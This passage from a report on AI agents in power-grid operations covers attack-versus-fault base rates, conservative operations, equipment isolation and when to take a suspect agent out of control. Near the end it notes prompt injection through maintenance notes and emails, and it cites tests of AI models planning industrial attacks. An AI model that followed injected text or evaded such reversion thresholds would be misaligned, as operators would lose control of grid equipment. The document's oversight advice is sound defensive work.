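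An agent could do much of the fetching and comparing in such an investigation. Idaho National Laboratory's program *Operational Process for Trigger Identification and Comprehension (OPTIC)* already helps staff judge whether an anomaly may be malicious or is a maintenance matter. *Identifying Adversarial Cyber-Activity in Operational Technology Environments Using Bayesian Networks* describes a Bayesian network built by researchers at the Idaho and Sandia laboratories, a model that updates the probabilities of different causes as evidence arrives. Any such update has to start from a base rate for each cause.

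### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of faults. The probability that a flagged anomaly is an attack depends heavily on how common attacks are. The table shows the detector's results for 100,000 anomalies (all figures are illustrative).

| | 1 anomaly in 1,000 is an attack | 1 anomaly in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
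| Attacks flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Faults flagged | 1,998 | 1,980 |
| Chance that a flagged anomaly is an attack | 4.5% | 32% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds of attack after the flag = odds before × (chance of a flag in an attack ÷ chance of a flag in a fault)

The last term is 95% ÷ 2% = 47.5, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 21, or a 4.5% probability of an attack. The flag has made an attack about 45 times as likely as before, but a fault is still far more likely.

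If six in 17 anomalies were attacks, as in the 22-second training recording, 96% of this detector's flags would be correct. A developer who tested it on that mix and quoted that figure to control-room operators would badly mislead them.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more attacks. If 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that caught every attack would raise the probability that a flagged event is an attack only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting false flags from 2% of faults to 0.2% would instead raise it to 32%.

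A company can estimate its own base rate from its maintenance records. If it has investigated 2,000 lost communications links and found no attack, the true share caused by attacks is probably below 1 in 670 (again illustrative). That holds only if the investigators would have recognised an attack, and the engineers at Petro Rabigh at first did not recognise theirs. The share will also differ between kinds of anomaly, so a company shouldn't use the figure for lost links to judge a mouse pointer that moves by itself. An agent should work with a range of base rates and show how much its answer depends on them.

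### Counting related alarms once

A second alarm can be strong evidence of an attack or almost none, depending on whether the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose the base rate of attacks is 1 in 1,000 and two detectors with the same error rates both flag an anomaly. If their errors are independent, the agent can multiply the odds of an attack by 47.5 for each flag, which raises the chance of an attack from 4.5% after the first flag to 69% after the second. A third independent flag raises it to 99%.

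Now suppose both detectors read data from the same remote terminal unit, and the unit is broken. Whatever fooled the first detector will probably fool the second. If the second flag follows the first in 98% of attacks and 80% of faults, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the chance of an attack rises from 4.5% to 5.5%. An agent that treated these flags as independent would report 69% and could send the security team after a broken circuit board. (The figures are illustrative.)

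The agent therefore needs to know whether its alarms share a device, a power supply, a clock, a communications link or a recent software update. The same applies to NERC's first warning sign, in which several control-room systems fail together. A shared server is an obvious possible cause, and the coincidence becomes more worrying once staff have ruled out such links. Repeated answers from one language model call for the same caution, because agreement among three copies that read the same data is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

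### Old base rates and new attackers

A base rate of attacks taken from past records will be too low if attackers have since become more numerous or capable, and events in 2026 gave good reason to think they had. On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an active threat to the small computers that control industrial equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to write their tools, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still studying their targets and preparing. NSA's announcement of the warning (2026) lists energy generation and distribution among the targeted sectors.

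Some attacks have already had physical effects. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on US water systems and cites a report in The Telegraph that a British power plant shut down for four days after hackers broke in. The shutdown did not affect Britain's wider power supply. Experts told Sabin that AI has reduced the time and expertise intruders need, but has not fundamentally changed how they break in.

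Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The others varied widely, down to about 5% for one model. The tests covered only planning, and outsiders can't easily check the results because Frenos did not name the models.

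None of this establishes a new base rate, because many attempts fail before they cause an anomaly on a grid, and nobody has published a count of those that succeed. But if attacks rose from 1 in 1,000 anomalies to 5 in 1,000, the chance that a flag from the detector above was caused by an attack would rise from 4.5% to 19%. The detector might also catch fewer than 95% of attacks if new tools leave unfamiliar traces.

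A company should not raise every estimate of the likelihood of an attack after an alarming headline. A warning about industrial controllers makes an attack more plausible when such a controller malfunctions, but it gives little reason to suspect one when the problem is in a transformer whose oil samples have been bad for years. The company should date its base rates, record which equipment they cover, and review them when the agencies issue a new warning.

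### What the agent should report

"Probable cyberattack" is a poor message for an operator, and so is "17.3% probability of attack". The first hides the uncertainty, and the second suggests a precision that no base rate can support. A useful report gives a range and lets the reader check the reasoning. Here is an illustrative one for a breaker that opened unexpectedly:

| Part of the report | Example |
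|---|---|
| What happened | The breaker opened at 14:12. The available logs contain no command to open it, and no relay reported a trip. |
| Estimate | 5% to 30% chance of an attack, for base rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Evidence for an attack | A breaker at another substation opened four minutes later, also without a recorded command. |
| Evidence for a fault | Both substations received the same software update last week. |
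| What would raise the estimate | A login from an unfamiliar account shortly before 14:12 |
| What would lower it | A technician finds that the relay did trip but failed to report it. |
| What is missing | Network logs from the second substation |

The software update is a possible innocent explanation and a reason not to count the two breakers as independent evidence. Staff can see from the line about missing logs where to look next.

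Conventional software should calculate the range, because a language model can produce a convincing number without calculating anything. The model can still gather the evidence and explain the result in plain words.

The agent must be allowed to answer "unknown". This is the right answer when essential logs are missing, when the event resembles nothing in the agent's data, or when reasonable assumptions put the probability of an attack anywhere from 1% to 80%. Answering 50% instead would be a strong claim that attacks and faults are equally likely. When the agent answers "unknown", it should also state what it would need to give a better answer. A company should track how often it gets this answer, since an agent that abstains as often as the extra-trees classifier did would be of little use.

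An unknown cause should also stay "unknown" in the records. Under CyOTE, an anomaly without enough evidence of malice goes to the maintenance team, and Idaho National Laboratory recommends keeping a record to compare with later anomalies. Filing the anomaly as a confirmed fault will unjustifiably lower the company's estimated base rate for attacks and make the record harder to find if the same controller fails again two months later.

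## Operating cautiously while the cause is unknown

When an agent reports that the cause of an anomaly is unknown, operators still have to run the grid. They can declare conservative operations, a mode in which they keep power flows further below their limits, hold more generation in reserve and put off work that can wait. Control rooms use this mode mostly for hurricanes and ice storms, but an unexplained anomaly can justify it too.

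### An unknown cause can be reason enough

PJM's Manual 13 lists the usual triggers for conservative operations: storms, forest fires, fuel problems, solar storms that disturb the earth's magnetic field, and attacks or credible threats of them. It also includes cases where "PJM enters an unknown operating state". PJM's chapter on sabotage adds "outages with unknown causes" to the conditions that warrant "possible conservative operations". A dispatcher can therefore ask for conservative operations without first deciding whether the cause is a fault or an attack. The word "possible" leaves room for judgement, so one unexplained trip on a minor line need not put the whole region on alert. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) does not list either passage among the sections revised in June 2026, so the rule predates the current edition.

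Other grid operators have similar rules. SPP, which coordinates the grid across much of the central United States, can declare an advisory for "weather, environmental, operational, terrorist, cyber or other events", according to SPP's *Current Grid Conditions*. ISO New England's *Master/Local Control Center Procedure No. 2* (2024) lets the supervisor on shift issue an abnormal conditions alert for "any other condition" that threatens reliability. The alert can cover the whole region or a single local area.

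PJM used the mode for a very vague threat on 6 January 2021, after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. *Grid operator prepped for emergency during Jan. 6 attack* (Willson, 2022) reports that PJM declared conservative operations across its whole region of 13 states and Washington, D.C., at 5:30 p.m. and lifted the declaration at 11:59 p.m. the next day. A PJM vice president described it to FERC as "a modest step" that gave the company flexibility to go further. A spokeswoman later said there had been "very little change in operations", so the declaration worked mainly as a notice to be ready.

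### What each measure protects against

The cautious mode consists mainly of wider safety margins. Under its procedure for heavy demand and low voltage, PJM normally keeps the power flowing into an area 50 MW below the level at which the voltage there becomes unstable, and may increase that gap to 300 MW, depending on the route. With an illustrative limit of 5,000 MW, the wider gap would cut the permitted flow from 4,950 to 4,700 MW, and generators nearer the customers would have to produce the other 250 MW.

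The gap also protects against wrong readings. Suppose a fault or sensor spoofing makes the meters on this route read 200 MW too low. If they showed 4,950 MW, the true flow would be 5,150 MW, which is over the limit. If they showed 4,700 MW, the true flow would be 4,900 MW, which is still safe.

Planning for two failures instead of one reduces how much power operators can send. In conservative operations, PJM may plan for selected pairs of losses, or for the largest disturbance its engineers consider credible. Suppose three parallel lines share a flow equally, and each can carry 500 MW in an emergency. Operators can send 1,000 MW if they plan for the loss of one line, but only 500 MW if they plan for the loss of two. A grid with a total of 1,000 lines and transformers has 499,500 possible pairs, so someone has to choose which ones to plan for. If a breaker has opened for no known reason, sensible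 choices include the neighbouring lines and any equipment that depends on the same software or communications link, because both faults and intruders can spread to them.

The other measures also have a use under either cause:

| Measure | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Holding more reserves | Replaces a generator that fails next | Replaces a generator that an intruder shuts down |
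| Cancelling maintenance and returning equipment to service | Leaves more lines and generators to share the load | Does the same, and removes an innocent explanation for the next odd event |
| Freezing software updates | Keeps new bugs out of the control room | Makes an unexpected change stand out |
| Sending staff to substations | Lets someone read meters and report if a link fails | Lets someone contradict falsified readings |
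| Checking fuel at generators that can start without the grid | Speeds recovery from a blackout | Does the same |

PJM also suggests considering a "no touch" maintenance stance. This helps investigators as well as operators, because a breaker that moves when nobody is supposed to be working on the equipment is much harder to explain as somebody's mistake. It can also hinder an investigation, since a technician may need to open a cabinet to find out what went wrong. A freeze on software updates could delay a security fix, but PJM lets its management authorise exceptions to the freeze.

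Some of these measures take days. At noon on 25 June 2026 PJM recalled every generator in its region that was out for maintenance, and PJM's *Posting 105263* (2026) gave the owners until just after midnight on 29 June to finish. PJM's *Posting 105084* (2026), from May, also allowed about three and a half days. A recall can't help in the first hour of an anomaly, but postponing a job that hasn't started can, so an agent's list of maintenance work should separate jobs already under way from those that haven't started.

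### When someone else may be operating the equipment

PJM has a separate procedure for a suspicious operation of a member company's equipment. It covers breakers that open or close, lines and transformers that go in or out of service, altered relay settings, and generators that someone shuts down remotely. PJM's staff take these steps:

1. The dispatcher confirms with the owner that an unauthorised party initiated the operation.
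2. Dispatchers alert PJM's Operations Emergency Response Team, which determines the best operating strategy.
3. The shift supervisor declares conservative operations as necessary.
4. Dispatchers cancel maintenance in the affected area, try to return equipment to service and consider a "no touch" stance.
5. PJM discusses the plan with the transmission owners, checks fuel at the generators that can restart a dead grid, and considers staffing the most important of them.

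PJM also informs its incident team, the other members and neighbouring grids.

An owner can usually find out within minutes whether anyone on its staff opened the breaker. If nobody did, the cause may be an intruder, a relay that failed to report its trip, or a bug in the control software, and the owner often can't yet tell which. Under PJM's general rule on unknown causes, the shift supervisor can declare conservative operations on that basis alone while the owner keeps looking.

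Once the threat is over, the owner identifies all the equipment that may have been affected and verifies its relay settings. Normal grid operation is not evidence that the settings are correct, because a relay with altered settings can appear normal until the next short circuit, when it trips too late or disconnects a healthy line.

### Actions that help under either cause

PJM keeps nearly identical lists of actions for physical attacks and for a cyber event that shuts down its own EMS. Both include more cautious limits, larger reserves, cancelled maintenance, staffed substations and fuel checks, and both suggest telling generators in advance how to run if they lose contact. The main difference is that without its EMS, PJM must also dispatch generators by hand.

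The overlap suggests that while the cause is unknown, an agent should prefer actions that help whether it is a fault or an attack, and that someone can undo. A reserve generator can be shut down again, and a postponed job can be rescheduled. Disconnecting a healthy substation on suspicion breaks this rule because it helps only if there is an intruder.

The rule is incomplete because cautious measures can have side effects. Spain's operators followed the rule when they cut exports and reconnected lines, but those steps also raised the voltage shortly before the blackout. PJM's instruction to return equipment to service could also raise the voltage on a lightly loaded grid. Before recommending a cautious measure, an agent should use conventional software to check how the measure would affect flows and voltages at that moment.

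Those studies use the same doubtful readings, so it is safer for the agent to begin with measures that do little harm if the data are false. For example, if the frequency reading is low, the agent can start a reserve generator and leave it at low output until a second instrument confirms the reading, and only then raise the output by 500 MW in response.

Waiting to identify the cause can also make an event worse. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that on 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing 3.8 gigawatts from the grid, the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. After a loss of demand that large, generation has to come down, whether the cause was a voltage dip, a software bug or an intruder. An agent that kept its batteries at full discharge until it understood the event would add to the surplus.

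### A worked example

Whether an agent should carry on, switch to conservative operations or disconnect suspect equipment depends on what each option would cost if the anomaly were a fault and if it were an attack. The table gives illustrative costs in arbitrary units, which could stand for tens of thousands of dollars.

| Choice | Cost if it is a fault | Cost if it is an attack | Expected cost at a 4.5% chance of attack |
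|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 0 | 1,000 | 45 |
| Conservative operations | 10 | 200 | 18.6 |
| Isolate the equipment | 100 | 50 | 97.8 |

The 4.5% is the chance of an attack after one alarm from the detector in the previous section, when 1 anomaly in 1,000 is an attack. If p is the chance of an attack, then

expected cost = (1 − p) × cost if it is a fault + p × cost if it is an attack.

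For conservative operations, this is 0.955 × 10 + 0.045 × 200, or about 18.6. Caution is justified even though a fault is still far more likely than an attack.

The better of two choices changes where their expected costs are equal. Carrying on and conservative operations have equal expected costs when 1,000p = 10(1 − p) + 200p, which gives p = 10 ÷ 810, or about 1.2%. Conservative operations and isolation have equal expected costs at p = 90 ÷ 240, or 37.5%. Between those two values, conservative operations have the lowest expected cost.

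That range is wide enough to make a rough estimate useful. The same alarm meant a 4.5% chance of attack with one base rate and 32% with another, and no operator could determine which base rate was right during an incident. Both figures lie between 1.2% and 37.5%, so the operator can choose conservative operations in either case. An ordinary anomaly with no alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, which is below the range and calls for normal operation. Two independent alarms raised the chance to 69%, where isolation has an expected loss of about 66, compared with 141 for conservative operations.

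Without the cautious option, the operator would have to either carry on or isolate equipment, and the better choice would switch at a 9.5% probability of attack. The decision to disconnect equipment would then depend on which disputed base rate the operator used. Much of the value of conservative operations comes from avoiding that choice.

The result depends on the costs, and a company would have to estimate its own. The next table changes one cost at a time.

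| Change to the example | Conservative operations are cheapest | Best choice at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | From 1.2% to 37.5% | Conservative operations |
| Caution costs 50 in a fault, not 10 | From 5.9% to 25% | Carry on |
| Caution leaves attack damage at 600, not 200 | From 2.4% to 14.1% | Conservative operations |
| Isolation costs 15 in a fault, not 100 | From 1.2% to 3.2% | Isolate |
| Carrying on costs 20 in a fault, not 0 | From 0% to 37.5% | Conservative operations |

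The second row could describe a mode that has lasted five days, or one declared when spare generation is scarce. The fourth could describe a redundant meter or a spare communications link, which operators can disconnect with little risk. In the last row, ignoring a real fault is itself harmful, as it would be at a substation that has just lost one of two transformers. Caution is then better than carrying on whether the cause is a fault or an attack, so the operator can choose it without estimating how likely each is.

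The estimated loss from an ignored attack is the hardest number to justify. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the probability of attack at which caution is worthwhile from 1.2% to 0.1%, so nearly every anomaly would trigger the cautious mode. An agent should show operators which estimated loss most affects its recommendation, because they can challenge an assumed 10,000 more easily than a final score.

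Planners already reason this way about reserves. Brattle, a consultancy, calculated a spare-capacity target for Texas of 9% to 11% by balancing the cost of more reserves against the cost of failing to supply customers. It called this target "risk-neutral", meaning that it counts only average costs, as does the example above. A company that particularly fears a rare disaster might reasonably spend more on caution than the average justifies.

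### What caution costs

An energy consultant told Willson that the reserves grid operators add in PJM's region usually come from coal and gas plants, which are the most expensive to run. PJM paid nothing for such reserves during the Capitol declaration, so that declaration cost almost nothing.

Permanent caution can be expensive, as it has been in Texas. After a winter storm left millions of people without power in February 2021, ERCOT adopted "Conservative Operations", a standing policy of holding larger reserves. The state's independent market monitor later told lawmakers that the policy had already cost consumers an extra $210 million to $385 million, Utility Dive reported. McDonald and Reimers (2025) wrote for the monitor, in *IMM Comments on 2026 AS Methodology*, that ERCOT's proposal for 2026 would hold an average of 8.3 GW in two types of reserve. They calculated that 3.6 GW would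 keep the chance of having to disconnect customers to one year in ten, and that more than 3 GW of the proposed total would add no reliability.

Part of the difference arose because ERCOT set its reserves so that it would rarely have to issue a Watch, a warning that reserves have fallen below 3,000 MW. It does not begin disconnecting customers until reserves reach about 1,500 MW. McDonald and Reimers calculated that this choice alone raised the target by 43%, while halving the accepted chance of disconnections would have raised it by only 10%. The Texas regulator sided with ERCOT pending further study, and the monitor concedes that past conditions are an imperfect guide to a grid that is changing quickly. The developers of an agent could make a similar mistake if they reward it for preventing warnings rather than harm. *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026)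 still included conservative operations among its highlighted topics in August 2026, more than five years after the storm.

Caution also delays repairs. On 12 May 2022, during unusually hot weather, ERCOT cancelled major maintenance due to start the next day at a Calpine plant, and the plant broke down on the 13th, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). ERCOT announced that day that six plants had failed, removing a total of about 2,900 MW. A trade association said several of them had postponed work at ERCOT's request. ERCOT at first denied that the delays had caused any of the failures, then said it was checking. One day's delay probably did not wear out Calpine's equipment, so the case is weak evidence that caution caused the breakdown, but better evidence that a plant overdue for repair is an unreliable reserve.

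The conflict returned in October 2026, when warm weather arrived during maintenance season and PJM recalled generators from planned work (PJM, *Operations Update*, 2026). An unexplained anomaly makes the choice even harder, because the postponed job may be the one that would have fixed it. If anyone had scheduled a replacement for the bad bushing at North Hyde, cancelling it would have been a serious mistake.

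Under ISO New England's procedure, companies stop work that could make a generator less reliable, put an important line at risk, interrupt communications or degrade a SCADA computer. But a company can ask to continue a particular job, and if a job cannot stop, the crew must take precautions. An agent can help by flagging any postponed work on the equipment behind the anomaly.

### Alarms meant to provoke caution

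An adversary could try to exploit this caution by raising false alarms to drive up the grid company's costs. With the costs in the example, 20 needless declarations would cost 200 units, as much as one real attack on a prepared grid. Repairs would also fall behind, and operators would start to distrust the alarms.

Companies can limit the damage by matching the size of the response to the evidence. A phone call, a second reading and a study of possible failures take little effort, so one doubtful alarm can justify them. Region-wide reserves and a maintenance recall should require support from a source that doesn't share the suspect device or link. Declaring cautious mode locally costs less than declaring it across a region. The shift supervisor should also see how often the mode has been in force recently and what it has cost, because each declaration can look reasonable by itself.

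The agent should not respond to a run of false alarms by quietly ignoring that type of alarm, since a real attack might look the same. It should report repeated alarms with no physical cause to the security team, even if a faulty sensor is the more likely explanation.

PJM makes its response less predictable by publishing only part of it. According to its manual, a solution tailored to a crisis would not appear in a public document. PJM also does not post emergency actions on its public website during a physical attack or the loss of its energy management system.

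### What the agent prepares and what people decide

Declaring the mode affects hundreds of companies and costs other people money, so the decision belongs to the shift supervisor or, for a local alert at ISO New England, to the system operator at a local control centre. An agent can do much of the work leading up to the decision. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the tasks.

| Measure | What the agent can do | Who decides |
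|---|---|---|
| Declaring or ending the mode | Draft the case, with a range of probabilities and costs | Shift supervisor |
| Reducing power transfers | Have conventional software calculate the new limits and side effects | Dispatcher |
| Planning for two failures | Rank the pairs that share a location, link or software | Engineers and dispatchers |
| Postponing maintenance | Sort jobs by their effect on the grid and flag possible repairs | Dispatcher, with the equipment's owner |
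| Sending staff to substations | List the sites where a person's reading would settle the most | Shift supervisor and the owner |
| Keeping a battery partly charged as a reserve | Do it alone | People who set the limits beforehand |

Sorting maintenance is probably the easiest place to start, because CAISO's agents already review hundreds of outage requests a night and leave the decisions to staff. The agent acts on the grid by itself only in the last row.

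The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has built a prototype called PowerDrone, in which a reinforcement-learning controller uses fast measurements to detect hostile conditions and steer the grid back to a secure state. It can change the network's configuration as well as generation. PNNL developed it using simulated attacks, so for now it would be best used in a control room to propose actions for the dispatcher to approve.

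### Returning to normal

PJM cancels conservative operations "when appropriate" and says little more about when the mode should end. That gives the shift supervisor useful freedom but leaves an agent with no condition to check. PJM is more specific about its freeze on software updates. The announcement includes a start time and a predicted end, and PJM can lift or extend the freeze as conditions change.

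Conservative operations could work the same way. In July 2026, SPP extended an advisory for its western area until midnight at the start of 1 August and gave uncertainty in its forecasts as the reason, according to NMPP Energy's *SPP is Extending the Conservative Operations Advisory*. An end time forces somebody to review the decision, but the mode shouldn't end automatically then, because the supervisor may be too busy with the emergency to renew it.

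A company could ask its shift supervisor to confirm the following before ending the mode after an unexplained anomaly:

1. The grid can again survive its worst single loss, and reserves meet the normal requirement.
2. The state estimator is solving, and live readings that agree with independent sources have replaced any substituted values.
3. The owner has inspected the suspect equipment and verified its relay settings.
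4. No related anomaly has appeared for a period that engineers chose beforehand.
5. Staff have either found the cause or reduced the chance of an attack enough that caution no longer pays.

The last condition can be met without ruling out an attack. Suppose inspections bring the chance of an attack down to 1%. In the original example, resuming normal operations now has an expected cost of 10, while another round of conservative operations would cost 11.9, so ending the conservative mode is the better choice.

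Operators can also return to normal in stages. On 23 November 2025, New England lost generation at about 5:41 p.m. and could not meet its reserve requirement. ISO New England's *Power system reliability maintained during Sunday evening reserve shortage* (2025) reports that operators ended the more serious declaration, a Power Caution, at 7 p.m. but kept the abnormal conditions alert until 9 p.m. After an unexplained anomaly, operators could release the extra generators first, since they cost the most, while staff stay at the substation and the agent keeps comparing readings.

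## Isolating equipment and taking the agent out of control

Conservative operations give the grid more room for error but leave the suspect equipment connected. Operators may have to cut that equipment off if the evidence of an attack becomes strong enough, or run the grid without the agent if the agent itself looks unreliable. Both steps take away something operators use to see or control the grid, so a company should prepare for them.

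### What isolation stops and what it costs

Isolation can mean opening breakers so that no current reaches a piece of equipment, as engineers did at North Hyde before firefighters went in. In cybersecurity, it usually means cutting off a device's or network's communications. If operators cut off communications with a substation's remote terminal unit, the lines there still carry power and the local protective relays still work, but the control room loses its readings from the unit and its remote control of the breakers.

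| What operators isolate | What it stops | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| One remote terminal unit | False readings and unauthorised commands that pass through it | Sight and remote control of that substation |
| A data link to another company | Bad data from that company | Its good data too |
| The connection between the office network and OT | An intruder moving from office computers into grid control | Remote support, and any tool that runs on the office side |
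| The whole control network | Commands from anywhere outside | Automatic exchanges with neighbouring grids and dispatchers |

Isolating a control network can unexpectedly cut off services it shares with office systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) lists logins, backups and clocks among the services that the two often share. If a control network gets its time from an office server, its clocks may drift after isolation, and investigators may no longer be able to tell which of two breakers opened first. The directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss such dependencies. It also wants companies to keep a printed copy of the plan.

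### The dispute over cutting an intruder off

The *Cyber Planning for Response and Recovery Study* (2020), by staff from the US regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC, drew on interviews with eight utilities and warned that "containment is not always the best option". Malware may be programmed to erase data or make equipment unusable if it loses contact with its owner. Isolating a system too soon can also disrupt operations, and utility staff admitted that quick decisions based on a first assessment had sometimes turned out badly. If an intruder has been inside for a long time, watching before isolating anything may show how far the intrusion reaches.

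Tony Turner of Fortress Information Security disagreed. He told Utility Dive that destructive malware of this kind was possible but largely a "Hollywood scenario", and that companies should usually cut off access as quickly as they can. He argued that most intruders are low-skilled opportunists and that waiting gives them time to do damage.

Other experts in the same article agreed more with the official report. Rick Moy of Tempered, another security company, pointed out that any action against an infected machine alerts the intruder, who may still have other footholds. Katie Teitler, an analyst at TAG Cyber, warned that taking some industrial systems offline could stop a power plant from delivering electricity.

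Turner assumes an ordinary intruder and a connection the company can do without. Those who favor waiting assume a patient intruder with several ways in, and a security team that can watch without losing control of the situation. Neither side gave figures for how often malware reacts to disconnection or how often intruders do damage while defenders watch.

How long a team can study malware before disconnecting the affected equipment depends heavily on the risks of acting and waiting. As an illustration, suppose immediate disconnection has a 2% chance of triggering destructive malware, and studying the malware first would cut that to 1%. If an intruder who stays connected has a 0.5% chance per hour of doing equal damage, two hours of study would cancel the benefit. At 0.05% per hour, that would take 20 hours.

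The disagreement is also narrower than it appears from the warning. FERC and NERC describe utilities that let an operator disconnect OT from the office network immediately, sometimes when the only malicious activity is on the office side. FERC and NERC ask that response plans allow for destructive malware and that staff test how the OT network behaves on its own. They also report that the utilities regard disconnection only as containment. Removing the intruder requires finding every compromised system, and a response team can never be sure it has found them all.

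Preparation makes a quick disconnection less risky. Many of the utilities ran control software on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Staff can save a copy of a virtual machine as evidence and restore a clean version within minutes. Erasing data then does less harm, although a clean copy won't repair a damaged physical device.

### Later guidance favours early, partial isolation

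Since 2025, government agencies have put more weight on being able to disconnect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA started a non-binding initiative of the same name in May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), companies should plan for unreliable telecommunications and for intruders who may already have a foothold in operational technology.

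More detailed advice followed on 28 July 2026, when CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the Australians, the FBI and international partners. It includes a plan for a fictitious transmission company with five steps:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching OT.
2. Stop remote access to OT from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between OT and other systems.
4. Cut lower-priority connections to the OT of other organisations.
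5. Isolate OT and other vital systems completely.

The Australian Signals Directorate wants companies to define the trigger for each step in advance. A company can take the early steps on modest suspicion because they cause little disruption and leave the control room's view of the grid intact. This largely supports Turner. The directorate does not discuss malware that reacts to disconnection, so the 2020 warning still matters, especially if the intruder is already inside. Even the first step could cut malware off from the attacker controlling it, so staff should save clean copies of their systems well before they need to take that step.

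Complete isolation is hard to sustain. Staff must transfer by hand the information that systems used to exchange automatically, security updates fall behind, and people bring in files on removable media that may be infected. The directorate accepts that companies with widely scattered sites may not be able to isolate their systems physically in full, and advises strong encryption where they must use a telecom company's lines.

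Operators can also isolate selectively. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes three strategies. A site with few internal barriers can isolate itself only by cutting every external connection. A site with more internal barriers can cut just the affected service, such as one supplier's remote access. A site with a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, can keep sending measurements out while it blocks everything else. NCSC adds that some data flows may need an exemption because losing them would be unsafe.

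An agent on the office side loses its data at step 3 unless a one-way link stays open. With that link it can still warn operators, but a person has to carry out any action. The isolation plan should therefore state who or what takes over the agent's work at each step. People should decide whether to isolate equipment, as with other drastic switching. Moy's point gives another reason for this, since an agent that cut off one infected device by itself could alert an intruder whom the security team was still tracing.

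### The agent as a possible cause

The agent itself can fail or be compromised. Saman Zonouz, who runs a power-grid security laboratory at Georgia Tech, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid". According to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), several of the laboratory's studies showed that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems. Zonouz does not expect anyone to build AI that never fails or comes under attack, so he aims for a grid that keeps operating safely when either happens.

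A language-model agent has a weakness that a conventional state estimator lacks, because the agent reads text as well as measurements. Outage requests, maintenance notes and emails come from people both inside and outside the company. The risks listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC include prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions its owner never gave.

The agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Its accuracy may decline as the grid changes, or a software update may alter how it interprets a reading. Operators may not be able to tell a malfunctioning agent from a manipulated one, because both can give strange advice. They can revert to conventional control before they know the cause, but they will need to know it before they put the agent back into service.

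Operators should not rely on the agent, or on a second copy of the same model, to confirm that the agent is working properly. A person or separate, simpler software should decide whether to revert.

### Thresholds for reverting

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to establish a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour in the OT environment, so staff can tell when to maintain a system or restore it from a backup. Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Any process that uses AI needs a way to return to traditional automation or manual control.

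For an agent, a known good state could include the approved version of the model, its instructions, its permissions and the notes it keeps between shifts. Restarting the software may not remove a false note, so staff should restore a copy of the notes from before the trouble began.

The agencies leave the numbers to each company. The table shows what a set of thresholds might look like (all figures are illustrative).

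| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent's data is more than 30 seconds old | It stops acting and marks its advice as out of date |
| Its predicted line flows miss the measured flows by more than 5% in three checks in a row | It loses the authority to act but may still advise |
| It attempts a command outside its limits, even once | Conventional controls replace it until people have examined it |
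| Its model or instructions have changed without a recorded approval | The same |

Thresholds that are too tight take control away from healthy agents. If a healthy agent fails one check in 1,000 and software checks it every minute, it will lose control about 1.4 times a day. Requiring three failures in a row prevents most of these interruptions but lets a bad agent act for another two minutes. That delay is tolerable for an agent running a 20 MW battery with enforced limits, because the battery could add or withdraw at most two-thirds of a megawatt-hour in that time. It would be too long for an agent that could open transmission lines.

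Reverting should be automatic, but a person should decide whether to return control to the agent. Otherwise control could pass back and forth whenever a reading hovered around the threshold.

The agencies also want owners to write down how to bypass or replace the AI, and to keep an inventory of everything that relies on it. If an agent that sorts alarms by importance goes offline, operators may face hundreds of unsorted alarms unless an older sorting program is ready. Before buying an AI product, a company should ask the supplier whether operators can switch off the AI features themselves, and whether the product works without a permanent connection to the supplier's cloud. A product that needs the connection will fail as soon as the company isolates its control network.

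### Stopping halfway through a switching sequence

An emergency stop isn't always safe, because it can leave the grid in a condition that was meant to be temporary. Suppose an agent is moving a district's supply from transformer 1 to transformer 2 so that a crew can work on transformer 1. It connects transformer 2, runs both together for a minute, and then disconnects transformer 1, so the district has power throughout.

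While both transformers are connected, a short circuit would draw current through both. Suppose each alone would supply 12,000 amperes and the district's breakers can interrupt 20,000. Together the transformers could supply up to 24,000, more than the breakers can safely interrupt. Operators accept this risk for a minute. If someone shuts the agent down during that minute, both transformers stay connected and the risk remains. There may be no alarm, because voltages and flows look normal.

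Engineers can avoid this by having conventional software, not the agent, carry out the approved steps. Operators can then block new commands from the agent immediately while that software keeps the list of steps. Each list should mark where it is safe to pause and include the steps for reaching the nearest safe point from anywhere else.

If operators suspect the agent, however, they should not finish its plan until someone has checked the remaining steps against a fresh power-flow study and readings the agent did not supply. In the example, either disconnecting transformer 1 as planned or disconnecting transformer 2 again would end the risk. Disconnecting both would black out the district, so the operator must know which breakers have actually moved.

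### What an orderly handover includes

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that AI systems should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", but they do not specify what the person taking over should receive. A useful handover would contain at least the following items, shown with illustrative examples.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Last verified state | The 14:00 state-estimator solution, which readings phoned in from two substations support |
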